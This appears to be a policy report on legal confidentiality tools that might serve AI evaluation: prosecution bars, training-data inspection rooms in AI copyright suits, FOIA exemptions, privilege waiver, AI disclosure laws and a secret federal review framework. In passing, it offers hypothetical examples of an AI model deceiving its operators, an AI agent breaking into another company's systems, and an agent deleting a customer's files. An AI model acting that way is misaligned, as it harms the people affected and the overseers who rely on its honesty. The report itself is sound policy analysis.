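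People who have seen secrets also remember them, which can affect their later work. In 2010 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit considered when a court may restrict that work, in *In re Deutsche Bank Trust Company Americas and Total Bank Solutions, LLC*. A company called Island had sued Deutsche Bank over three patents on services that move customers' deposits between accounts. Island also had 19 related patent applications pending, at least 15 of them unpublished. Island's lawyers could have read the bank's confidential technical documents and then, even without meaning to, written new patent claims that covered the bank's products.

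Deutsche Bank therefore asked for a patent prosecution bar, which stops people who have read certain documents from helping to obtain patents in the same field. The trial court imposed one on Island's lawyers but exempted the lead lawyer, Charles Macedo. While the bank contested the exemption, a temporary order allowed Macedo to read the documents only if he refrained from helping to obtain patents on these services until a year after the case ended.

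The appeal court accepted that honest people cannot reliably keep what they have learned out of their later work, but it did not conclude that every patent lawyer should face a bar. The side asking for a bar must show that the information covered, the work prohibited, the subject matter and the duration all reasonably reflect the risk. Unreleased inventions might justify a bar, while financial data normally would not.

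The other side can then seek an exemption for a particular lawyer. It must show that the lawyer's patent work is unlikely to involve competitive decision-making, such as choosing what to patent in light of what a rival is doing, and that losing the lawyer would hurt it more than accidental use of the secrets would hurt its opponent. A lawyer who only files paperwork would probably qualify, but one who writes patent applications probably would not. The court acknowledged that the experience that makes a lawyer valuable to a client often also creates the risk. It sent Macedo's case back to the trial court to reconsider under this test.

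### Inspecting training data in AI copyright cases

Copyright suits have made AI developers disclose material they rarely show anyone. According to Futurism, the first outsiders to view OpenAI's training data were representatives of authors who had sued the company, including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates. The representatives had to use a locked-down computer in a secure room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters.

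The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved similar terms for The New York Times and several other newspapers in its *Stipulation and Order Re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2024). Visitors show photo identification, sign a log, and leave phones, cameras and drives outside. OpenAI may watch them from outside the inspection room, but only to check that nobody is copying or transmitting the data. It must also provide an unmonitored room nearby, with internet access, where the newspapers' lawyers and experts can talk.

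Visitors may not copy training data into their notes, but they may record file names and statistics such as the number of matches for a search. To take an extract away, they save it in a "Print Request" folder. OpenAI then has seven business days to supply it or object. If it objects, the two sides have three business days to discuss the objection before the newspapers can go to the judge.

Anthropic and the authors suing it in *Bartz v. Anthropic* proposed a similar arrangement in their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Training Data* (2025).

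| Term | New York Times v. OpenAI, approved October 2024 | Bartz v. Anthropic, proposed February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Training data | Training data and source code |
| Computer | Laptop linked to the machine that holds the data, with no access to unauthorized devices | No internet or access to unauthorized devices |
| Software | Tools sufficient for viewing and searching the data | Python and four named packages |
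| Notice for extra software | Seven days | Five days |
| Notice of readers' names | Five business days | Three days |
| Reply to a print request | Seven business days | Five business days |

The newspapers later agreed to nearly identical terms with Microsoft, another defendant, for data used in the later stages of training. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order Re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) commits Microsoft to reasonable efforts to let searches run around the clock, as the earlier order did for OpenAI. Without that commitment, the visitors could run automated searches only during office hours.

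Inspectors who use a developer's machines risk losing their work. In November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the newspapers' search data from one of two machines set up for the inspection, apparently by accident. 9to5Mac reported that the newspapers' lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching the training data since the start of that month.

Judges sometimes order a developer to hand over a copy of its data. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, the litigation that includes Silverman's and Coates's claims, the court ordered OpenAI to produce a training dataset and told the parties to file an updated security plan under seal, as Debevoise describes. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers 20 million anonymized ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI objected that this would invade users' privacy, but Wang found that the company had not explained how it would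 do so given the protective order (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025)). The protective order thus made it harder for OpenAI to refuse.

The guarantee did not keep the conversations within one group of plaintiffs, either. In a December memorandum, OpenAI (2025) also objected to an order to give the same conversations to the plaintiffs in a related class action. A court may therefore let more people see a developer's information later, even if the developer accepted strict limits on who could read it.

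Inspection terms also cannot guarantee that a company describes its data truthfully. In July 2026, the publishers asked the court for monetary penalties and other sanctions, alleging that OpenAI had misrepresented for two years how well it could search its training data and output logs. The New York Times (2026), one of the plaintiffs, reported that the publishers relied on a deposition that was largely redacted in the public court documents. These are allegations from OpenAI's opponents, but they concern a problem that a secure room cannot fix, because visitors depend on the company to tell them what data exists and how they can search it.

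### Whether protective orders increase disclosure

Researchers have counted protective orders much more often than they have measured their effects. In 1994 the federal judiciary's rules committees asked for a study of whether the orders were hiding dangers to public health or safety. The resulting study, Wiggins, Pecherski and Cort (1996), *Protective Order Activity in Three Federal Judicial Districts*, covered 38,179 cases, according to the Judicial Conference Rules Committees. Someone sought or obtained an order in about 5 percent of cases in two districts and in 8 to 10 percent in the third.

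Wiggins and colleagues examined 601 of those cases more closely. Judges granted about 40 percent of the motions for protective orders at least in part, and rejected only two of the 207 joint agreements. About half of the orders restricted the disclosure of material to others, and some of the others delayed or prevented discovery. The study did not test whether companies produced more documents, or produced them sooner, when they had an order.

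*Secrecy by Stipulation* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2024), the largest study since then, used machine learning to search the records of more than 2.2 million federal cases filed from 2005 to 2012. Judges granted between 95 and 97 percent of joint requests for protective orders, depending on the year. One judge quoted in the study admitted being willing to sign an order saying the moon was made of cheese if the lawyers asked. Among judges who had considered at least 25 joint requests, more than half had never refused one.

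Endo, in *Contracting for Confidential Discovery*, read 100 proposed joint orders from January 2018. Judges had approved 95 of them, but only 32 of those described specific types of information that needed protection or the harm that disclosure would cause. The court records showed no case where anyone had intervened to challenge a confidentiality label. A right of challenge may therefore not be enough by itself to prevent over-claiming.

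In a study summarized by Engstrom and colleagues, Chelsea Hanlock examined 595 suits against New York City police officers, 139 of which had joint protective orders. The reason given in most of the orders was that the city would not produce the documents without one. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, likewise describes manufacturers that object to document requests until an order is in place. Protective orders evidently do get documents released in such cases. But defendants already have a legal duty to produce relevant material, so some may be withholding it just to get broader secrecy.

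Theoretical arguments conflict over what companies would do if they could not count on confidentiality. Arthur Miller, a law professor, argued that they would fight harder over every document. Abner Mikva, a former federal judge, suggested that they might instead offer a generous settlement before discovery began. Engstrom and colleagues treat the question as unresolved. A convincing test would have to compare similar cases with and without protective orders, which is difficult because parties seek orders when their documents are sensitive. Researchers would also need to know what the companies had withheld.

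Even good evidence from lawsuits would be an uncertain guide to AI evaluation, because courts compel companies to produce documents, while most AI evaluation is voluntary. A court can punish a company for withholding documents, so a protective order mainly affects how hard the company resists, whereas a developer can decline an evaluator's request.

### Two breaches and their penalties

In the patent litigation between Apple and Samsung, Samsung's outside law firm, Quinn Emanuel, received an expert report containing confidential terms of Apple's patent licences, including one with Nokia. The firm failed to black out all the terms before making the report available to Samsung employees. The terms were valuable to Samsung because it negotiated its own licences. In 2014 Magistrate Judge Paul Grewal ordered the firm to pay Apple's and Nokia's legal costs of more than $2 million. He declined to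 impose harsher sanctions because there was too little evidence of deliberate misuse.

The breach involving Zyprexa, a drug for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, was intentional. David Egilman, a doctor serving as an expert witness for patients, had received documents from the manufacturer, Eli Lilly, and wanted their contents to become public. In December 2006, he sent them to James Gottstein, an Alaska lawyer who had issued a subpoena for them in an unrelated case. Gottstein passed them to several recipients, including The New York Times, which reported that Lilly had played down the drug's links to weight gain and high blood sugar. Judge Jack Weinstein ordered those who had received the documents from Gottstein to return them, but copies were already on the internet. Egilman later paid Lilly $100,000 to settle.

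The penalties in both cases came after the harm. Apple and Nokia recovered costs, but Samsung's employees still knew the licence terms. The threat of punishment should encourage lawyers to check their redactions, but it is less likely to stop someone who believes that secrecy is endangering patients. Engstrom and colleagues cite research that found the leaked Zyprexa information had clarified the drug's risks.

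### What secrecy has cost the public

Protective orders have sometimes hidden lethal defects. After Brooke Melton, a 29-year-old nurse, died in a Chevrolet Cobalt, her parents sued General Motors and discovered that some people at the company had long known the car's ignition switch was faulty. A protective order that both sides had agreed to in 2011 prevented the parents from warning other drivers. GM recalled about 2.6 million vehicles in 2014, and investigators eventually linked the defect to 124 deaths, some while the order was in force. Kevin Vincent, a former chief counsel of the federal road safety agency, said the agency could have acted sooner if it had seen the evidence.

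In 2019 Reuters investigated how often judges allowed this kind of secrecy. It analyzed data on 3.2 million civil suits filed in federal courts between 2006 and 2016, and examined the 115 largest mass product-liability actions of the previous 20 years in more detail. It found that judges had let litigants seal material in at least 65 percent of product-liability actions. Engstrom and colleagues consider the study useful but note that it focuses on the largest cases and reveals little about protective orders themselves.

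A protective order covers what the two sides exchange, whereas sealing hides documents filed with the court. Sealing is supposed to be harder to obtain. A litigant must show a compelling interest in secrecy, and the judge must explain the decision document by document, according to a study abstract reproduced by LexBlog. But The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) reported that litigants had asked to seal documents in more than 30,000 federal cases over five years, often with little opposition or scrutiny.

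Engstrom and colleagues set out several arguments made by defenders of the current system. Miller wrote in 1991 that there was no evidence that protective orders had created significant risks to public health or safety, a claim that is much harder to maintain after the GM case. Other defenders argue that courts exist to settle disputes between the parties, and that checking every joint request for secrecy would distract judges from that job. They also predict that without protective orders, some people would take their disputes to private arbitration and some judges would refuse discovery altogether, so the public would learn even less. Engstrom and colleagues doubt the prediction about judges, reasoning that a document sensitive enough to justify refusing discovery is also sensitive enough to justify a protective order.

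The Reuters figures do not settle this disagreement because they show only how often judges allowed secrecy. They do not measure how many injuries earlier publication would have prevented or how many documents companies would have produced without secrecy. Reformers have generally proposed requiring judges to consider public health and safety before approving an order that conceals a hazard. This change would leave most commercial secrets protected. An agreement between a developer and an evaluator could include a similar exception for serious dangers.

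Secrecy can also make it harder for outsiders to compare evidence. In *Biazari v. Capital Safety, Inc. et al.*, a plaintiff asked to share confidential documents with people bringing related cases, partly to avoid repeating discovery. The American Association for Justice argues that lawyers who cannot share documents find it harder to notice when a defendant is withholding evidence. Evaluators bound by separate non-disclosure agreements have the same problem because they cannot compare the answers a developer gave each of them.

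### What evaluators can borrow from the courts

Evaluators could easily adopt tiers of access. A developer might let a whole evaluation team read its incident reports, but show the thresholds of its safety filters only to two named people who do no work for competitors. This would be better than applying the strictest rule to everything, since a team can only interpret an incident properly if its members can discuss it.

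Letting evaluators challenge confidentiality labels would also be useful, particularly if a label lapses when the developer doesn't defend it on time. The evaluator and developer would need to appoint a neutral person to settle disputes. But evaluators who hope for future access may be reluctant to complain, so the agreement could require the neutral person to review a random sample of labels even when nobody objects.

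Reading rooms suit training methods and other secrets that a developer fears losing to rivals. The AI copyright cases offer improvements, such as letting visitors take statistics away, run searches overnight and talk in private. But the court timetables are too slow for many evaluations. A week-long evaluation, like that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, could end before the developer had to answer a print request. An evaluator would need replies within hours. It would also be wise to keep backups of its work that the developer's engineers cannot erase.

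Work bars suit cases where an evaluator might later help a competitor, and some testing agreements could include them as cooling-off periods. The *Deutsche Bank* test would limit each bar to the subjects a person had seen information about and to work where that knowledge would matter. Someone who had studied a developer's training methods might be barred for a year from designing a rival's, but could still evaluate the rival's models. A broader bar could exclude people from evaluations that few others have the skills to do.

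A private agreement does not come with a judge who can punish a developer for misleading an evaluator. The publishers who suspect OpenAI of misleading them can question its employees under oath and ask the court to impose penalties. An evaluator with the same suspicion can ask more questions, report its doubts if the agreement allows, or withdraw. It may be able to sue for breach of contract, but only if the developer had promised to disclose the information.

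## Protecting submissions to government from forced release

A judge who issues a protective order keeps control over who reads the documents. When a developer sends the same documents to a government agency, they fall under public-records laws, which exist to let people see what the government holds. A public-records request, a subpoena or a court order can then force the agency to release them, and an official's promise of secrecy does not prevent this unless a law backs the promise.

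### When a company's documents become public records

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966 lets anyone request records from a federal agency, including documents that companies have sent it. The agency has to release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. If only part of a document is exempt, the agency must release the rest where it can reasonably separate the two. Requesters can sue if the agency refuses. FOIA covers the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department, but not private evaluators such as METR.

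Exemption 4 protects trade secrets, along with commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from someone outside government and that is "privileged or confidential". A training method fits easily, but an account of a model deceiving its operators might not. *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. Department of Justice* concerned whether the government could withhold the names of companies that helped it obtain a drug for executions. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in that case that information must be commercial in itself, and that it is not enough for disclosure to harm a company's business. Test results for a product on sale would probably qualify. A developer might have more trouble protecting a report of an incident that involved a research prototype and would mainly embarrass the company.

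The exemption allows an agency to keep information secret but does not require it to. The Trade Secrets Act adds some protection by making it a crime for federal employees to reveal confidential business information without legal authority. Agencies normally warn a company before releasing its documents, and the company can file a "reverse FOIA" suit to block the release. But FOIA's exemptions do not apply to requests from Congress, and they do not by themselves defeat a subpoena.

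### The nuclear industry's safety reports

The leading case on voluntary submissions arose from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. After the accident, the industry formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit whose members included every US nuclear plant operator. INPO gathered candid comments from plant employees and compiled them into safety reports. It sent the reports to its members, some others in the industry and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), on the condition that no recipient share them without its consent.

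Critical Mass Energy Project, a consumer organization, wanted to read the INPO reports. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1982) told the group in a letter that it held two kinds of INPO report under a formal agreement. The group sued the agency in 1984.

Courts then used a test from the 1974 case *National Parks and Conservation Association v. Morton*. Under it, commercial information was confidential only if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, or substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. The INPO reports did not fit the test neatly. Their value depended on contributors' frankness, and the NRC had to show that release would make contributors less frank.

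According to Casebriefsco's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, the first appeal panel agreed that INPO did not customarily publish its reports, but found too little evidence that releasing them would impair the NRC's ability to get them. INPO then joined the case, and the trial court ruled for the NRC because release would harm the agency's cooperation with INPO. A second panel rejected that reasoning and asked for findings on whether disclosure would lower the reports' quality. Before anyone could make those findings, the full appeals court set aside the panel's judgment and agreed to hear the case itself.

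In August 1992, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*. The majority kept the 1974 test for information that the government requires, but held that information given voluntarily is confidential if the provider would not customarily make it public. It reasoned that companies may stop volunteering information if an agency releases it. An agency that can compel submission will still receive the information, although perhaps in a less reliable form.

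Critical Mass objected that the NRC had the power to demand the reports. If voluntary submissions were kept secret, agencies and companies could keep information from the public by agreeing to leave its submission voluntary. The majority answered that FOIA does not require agencies to use their powers in whatever way makes the most information public. That is a fair reading of the statute, but the objection still has merit, because an agency that prefers voluntary cooperation may put off writing a rule that would require every company to submit the same facts.

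The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in March 1993. The Justice Department's *Supreme Court Lets Critical Mass Stand* (1993) advised agencies to judge each submission separately. For example, a company may choose whether to compete for a government contract, but the information it must supply to compete is still "required". The test is whether the agency used its authority to demand the information.

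*Critical Mass* is weaker as evidence about candor than as law. No court established that, without confidentiality, plant employees would have said less or INPO would have stopped sending its reports. The categorical rule made those findings unnecessary, so agencies could promise secrecy without having to prove in each case that the promise affected disclosure.

### What counts as confidential now

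The Supreme Court changed the test in 2019, in a case about food stamps. Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) for each participating store's annual food-stamp sales. The trial court accepted that competitors could use the data, for instance to decide where to open new stores. But it was not convinced that the harm would be "substantial", and it ordered the department to release the figures.

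The department chose not to appeal. It told the retailers about the ruling, and the Food Marketing Institute, their trade association, took over the case. A company that relies on an agency's promise may therefore have to defend that promise in court at its own expense.

The retailers won in the Supreme Court case *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the statute doesn't require substantial competitive harm. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The retailers met both conditions, since the government had promised them confidentiality for decades.

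The justices voted 6–3, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented in part and would have required some showing of harm. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who had written the dissent in *Critical Mass* as an appeals judge, joined him.

Because both conditions were met, the Supreme Court did not decide whether private information loses its protection when the government gives no assurance of confidentiality. The Justice Department has since issued guidance on this question. Agencies first ask whether the company customarily keeps the information private. If it does, an express or implied assurance from the government is enough to protect the information. Normally, information submitted without an assurance is also protected unless the government had indicated that it would publish it.

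A developer should still get the assurance in writing before it sends anything, because the guidance does not bind the courts and giving an assurance takes the agency little effort. The agreement could name the categories of material it covers and require the agency to notify the developer of any request for that material. It should not promise that the material will never be released, because the agency cannot guarantee that.

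Congress had also made secrecy harder to justify in 2016, with an amendment that did not apply to Argus Leader's older request. To withhold information under most exemptions, an agency must now reasonably foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. In *Seife v. FDA* (2022), a case about clinical trial records for a drug, the federal appeals court in New York held that for Exemption 4 this means harm to the commercial or financial interests of the company that submitted the information. Some proof of harm is therefore required again, though not proof of the "substantial" competitive harm in the 1974 test.

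The ruling in *Argus Leader* covers both required and voluntary information, because the Supreme Court saw no good reason to define "confidential" in two ways. The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) suggested that the broader protection could make some companies more willing to supply information, but could also reduce what the public can see. Both effects are plausible, but they were predictions made soon after the ruling.

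### How a disclosure to an agency can help private plaintiffs

A developer may worry more about people suing it than about newspapers. Two legal protections usually keep its lawyers' work from plaintiffs: attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications made to get legal advice, and work-product protection, which covers material prepared because of expected litigation. Showing the protected material to an outsider can forfeit these protections, which is called waiver. A FOIA exemption does not prevent waiver, so a document can be safe from a records request and still available to a plaintiff.

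During federal investigations of its accounting, the telecommunications company Qwest gave the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) more than 220,000 pages of privileged material under confidentiality agreements, and withheld another 390,000. Investors suing Qwest then asked for the material the agencies had received. Qwest argued for "selective waiver", under which a company could show privileged material to the government and keep its privilege against everyone else. In *In re Qwest Communications International* (2006), the federal appeals court in Denver rejected this argument.

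Qwest had warned that companies would stop cooperating without selective waiver. The court was not persuaded, partly because Qwest itself had cooperated without knowing whether courts would accept the doctrine. The agreements also left the agencies considerable freedom to share the documents. The argument from Qwest's cooperation is only partly convincing, since the company may have feared prosecution more than it feared the investors. An AI developer in a voluntary testing program faces much less pressure to hand over its lawyers' files. The 390,000 pages that Qwest withheld also show that a company can cooperate extensively and still keep back most of its privileged material.

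*In re Pacific Pictures* (2012) shows that a written promise of confidentiality may give little protection. Marc Toberoff, a lawyer for the heirs of Superman's creators, wanted prosecutors to investigate the theft of documents from his firm. Prosecutors issued a subpoena for the documents and promised in a letter not to give them to private parties unless a law or court order required it. After Toberoff handed them over, DC Comics, his clients' opponent, demanded them too. The federal appeals court in San Francisco held that he had waived attorney-client privilege by giving them to the government. It rejected selective waiver, which would have let him still withhold the documents from others, because the privilege exists to encourage people to be frank with their lawyers, not with the government. The court said any new protection to encourage disclosure to the government should come from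 Congress.

Most federal appeals courts that have considered selective waiver have rejected it. The main exception is the court in St. Louis, which accepted it in 1978. The committee that drafted a 2008 federal rule on waiver considered including a general selective waiver provision but left it out.

A 2006 federal law, 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), makes an exception for banks, which can give privileged information to their supervisors without losing the privilege against anyone else. It covers information submitted for any purpose in the course of supervision to federal and state bank supervisors, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and foreign banking authorities. No federal statute gives AI developers the same protection. Congress could write one in much the same words, naming the agencies that test models.

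Outside auditors fall somewhere between an agency and the company's own lawyers. In *United States v. Deloitte* (2010), the government sought documents from Dow Chemical's auditor, Deloitte, for a tax dispute with Dow. The D.C. Circuit held that Dow had not waived work-product protection by showing Deloitte its analysis of the expected litigation. A company waives that protection by disclosing material to an adversary, or to someone likely to pass it to one. Deloitte was neither, and its professional duties gave Dow reason to expect confidentiality. Attorney-client privilege is easier to lose, and showing a document to an outside auditor usually waives it.

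A private AI evaluator could rely on the same reasoning if it promised to keep the material confidential. Its argument would be weaker if it could publish whatever it learned, because a plaintiff could then argue that the evaluator was likely to pass the material to the developer's opponents. The argument is weaker still for an agency that might later bring an enforcement case, so a memo that stays protected when shared with an auditor could lose that protection when shared with a regulator.

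But privilege never covers the underlying facts. The logs of an AI agent that broke into another company's systems do not become privileged because a lawyer reads them. A developer can give an evaluator the logs and withhold the lawyers' assessment of who was at fault. This usually works well enough, but not when lawyers run the whole investigation and their report contains the only good explanation of the cause. Engineers could write a separate technical account for the evaluator, although a plaintiff could probably obtain that too.

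### Whether confidential submission brings more companies forward

The best evidence comes from initial public offerings (IPOs), in which companies first sell shares to the public. American companies used to file their IPO plans with the SEC in public, so competitors could read about their finances and products months before the sale, and everyone could see if a company abandoned the offering. The Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act of April 2012 let companies with annual revenue under $1 billion submit drafts confidentially and exempted those drafts from FOIA. A company had to publish its filings at least 21 days before it began formally marketing the shares, but could keep them secret if it withdrew before publishing them.

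Dambra, Field and Gustafson (2015), in *The JOBS Act and IPO Volume*, compared the number of IPOs before and after the Act, controlling for market conditions. They estimated that the Act led to 21 additional IPOs a year, an increase of 25 percent. The increase was largest among companies with the most to lose from disclosure, including biotechnology and pharmaceutical firms, as would be expected if the fear of informing competitors had been holding companies back. These firms were also more likely to use the provisions that let them file confidentially and sound out investors before committing themselves.

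Other explanations are possible because the Act changed several rules at once. Companies could also publish fewer years of accounts, say less about executives' pay and postpone an expensive audit requirement, so some may have decided to go public because it had become cheaper. *The JOBS Act and the Costs of Going Public* (Chaplinsky, Hanley and Moon, 2017) casts some doubt on this. It found no reduction in accounting, legal or underwriting fees for the IPOs of companies covered by the Act, but it did not rule out savings in later years.

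A more serious problem is that investors were unusually enthusiastic about biotechnology in 2013 and early 2014, and controls for general market conditions may not fully capture a boom in one industry. The study also had only about two years of data after the change. It provides good evidence that the Act increased IPOs, but weaker evidence of how much of the increase confidentiality caused.

The result also concerns participation more than candor. It suggests that temporary secrecy can persuade a hesitant company to start a process it might abandon. For AI, the closest equivalent is a developer deciding whether to submit a model for testing. The study cannot show whether the developer would reveal an awkward incident once testing had begun. Companies planning an IPO also had a strong reason to be accurate, because they expected to publish their filings and could be sued for misleading investors.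 A developer whose submission will stay secret permanently has less reason to be accurate.

### What the AI laws protect

Newer AI laws do not leave everything to general records law. They differ mainly in who receives the unredacted material.

| Law | Who outside the company receives unredacted material | What could force it out |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The European Commission's AI Office | A public-access request, if an overriding public interest outweighs commercial harm; criminal proceedings |
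| California SB 53 | The Office of Emergency Services, for incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments | A subpoena or court order, but not a state records request |
| New York RAISE Act | The state, for incident reports | A subpoena or court order; a records request if no exemption applies |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor, from 2028 | A subpoena to the developer or auditor; a records request for anything the state holds, if no exemption applies |

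The European Union's regulator, the AI Office, receives the most complete account. Companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act, give the office a model report when they release one of their most advanced models. The report explains what risks the company found, how it tested for them and why it considers them acceptable. The public gets only a summary, and only where one is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The company may omit details from the summary if they would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

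Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. They may request only data that is strictly necessary for their work, must secure it, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The limit on requests reduces what a leak could expose, but a company could also use it to dispute each request.

Article 78 does not make the reports completely secret. Authorities can still exchange information and issue warnings. People in the EU can also request the Commission's documents under a 2001 regulation on public access. The Commission must refuse if release would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A company therefore cannot be sure in advance whether the Commission would release its documents after a serious accident. British law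 creates similar uncertainty. The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department, and officials there must weigh the public interest before withholding information under the exemption for commercial interests.

California's SB 53 protects some submissions more firmly. Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law exempts these reports and summaries, as well as whistleblower reports, from the California Public Records Act. The exemption applies whether or not an incident is "commercial" or its release would help a competitor. The state may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but it must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security.

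A developer may redact the documents that SB 53 requires it to publish in order to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The state does not automatically receive that information, so an official who suspected that a redaction was unjustified would have to ask for it or open an investigation. The retention requirement preserves the information for such inquiries and for plaintiffs, since an exemption from records requests does not stop a court from ordering a company to produce its own files.

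The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have let the attorney general and the homeland security division read developers' safety protocols with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill in exchange for amendments that brought it much closer to California's law and gave oversight to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. For documents without a specific exemption, New York's general records law protects trade secrets and information whose release would cause "substantial injury" to a company's competitive position. This standard resembles the federal test that the Supreme Court discarded in *Argus Leader*, and it would do little to protect a report whose release would only embarrass the company.

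Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor cannot check a company's compliance from a redacted copy, so the audits will give private firms access to sensitive records. Public records laws generally do not cover the working papers of a firm that the developer hired, though they may cover whatever the state obtains from that firm. The auditor's papers can still be subpoenaed. *Deloitte* suggests that developers could show auditors some of their lawyers' work without waiving its protection, but state courts apply their own privilege rules and need not follow it.

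These provisions all govern who can receive a document. A records exemption does not prevent a regulator from punishing a developer on the basis of the developer's own report.

### The secret rules for testing AI models

The United States also has a voluntary federal program in which the government reviews advanced models before release. A June 2026 executive order called for the framework, and the administration finished it by August 1. Two days later, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it. In September, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked for its publication. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says officials had shown it to selected technology companies but had largely left out smaller and open-source developers.

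On August 7, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, filed a FOIA request for the framework, the names of the participating companies, and the program's legal basis. On September 1 it sued two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's argument that the executive branch was deciding which companies could release products, and which customers could use them, without oversight from Congress or the public.

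The government responded within two weeks with 132 pages but blacked out nearly all of their content. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found little in them beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions. In mid-September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including the framework's text and documents about its legal authority. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration then declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group that month.

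On October 30, the government refused to release the records and provided an index of what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) counted 30 records totaling 60 pages and found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31, 2026 | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (secrecy under another statute), 5 (privileged government communications) |
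| A draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming "trusted partners" cleared for early access to a model | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

The government claimed Exemption 4 only for the messages. It explained that the lists of trusted partners came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted for national security purposes. This is an ordinary use of the exemption, because a customer list has commercial value and a developer might not supply one if its rivals could read it.

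The government wrote the framework to describe its own procedure, so the need to keep companies forthcoming cannot justify its secrecy the way it justified the secrecy of INPO's reports. The administration argued instead that unauthorized disclosure could be expected to cause grave damage to national security. That may be true of some passages, such as those describing how testers look for dangerous cyber capabilities. It is less obviously true of any sections that cover which models qualify, how long a review takes and who may see a company's data.

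The claim under Exemption 5 also has a weakness. The exemption lets officials discuss policy frankly before they make a decision, but the Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975) that it does not generally protect the rules an agency has adopted and applies. The administration also invoked the privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents. In *Center for Effective Government v. Department of State* (2013), a federal trial court in Washington rejected a similar claim over a presidential directive on foreign aid because officials had distributed it widely within the government as a policy to follow. Protect Democracy could make the same argument about a framework that officials use to review models. It would still have to overcome the national security claim, on which judges usually defer to the government.

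Keeping the rules secret can also weaken the confidentiality guarantee. A developer deciding whether to take part needs to know which agencies will receive its model, whether they can share what they learn and how long they will keep it. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reported doubts about whether the program would work, because it was unclear what companies would give up and gain by taking part. The companies that saw the framework may have had answers, but a smaller developer that had not seen it would have to trust terms it had never read. The government could publish those terms, along with its criteria and deadlines, while keeping companies' submissions and sensitive test methods secret.

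## Limits on using disclosed information against the firm

The law keeps American companies' tax returns confidential, but the agency that receives the returns also decides how much tax those companies owe. Keeping information from the public does not help a firm that is worried about how the recipient will use it.

A firm that discloses damaging information needs limits on what the recipient may do with it. Several kinds of protection could apply if, for example, a developer tells a regulator that one of its AI agents deleted a customer's files and that engineers had overlooked an earlier warning.

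| Protection | What it prevents | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Use immunity (a use limit on punishment) | The regulator punishes the developer on the basis of the report or leads from it | The regulator punishes the developer using other evidence, such as the customer's complaint |
| Transactional immunity (a waiver of penalties) | The regulator penalizes the developer for the incident, whatever the evidence | The customer sues |
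| Privilege | The customer obtains the report or uses it in court | The customer proves the same facts from logs or witnesses |
| Removal of identities | Readers learn from the report who was involved | Readers work it out from the details |

### How pilots came to report their own mistakes

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 crashed into a mountain in northern Virginia, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same air traffic control instruction and barely missed the mountain. That airline quickly warned its own crews but not other airlines, according to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*.

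The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded in 1975 by inviting pilots, controllers and anyone else to report hazards. Under its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), the FAA would waive disciplinary action against everyone involved in a violation if any one of them reported it within five days. The waiver excluded accidents, crimes, reckless operations, gross negligence and willful misconduct.

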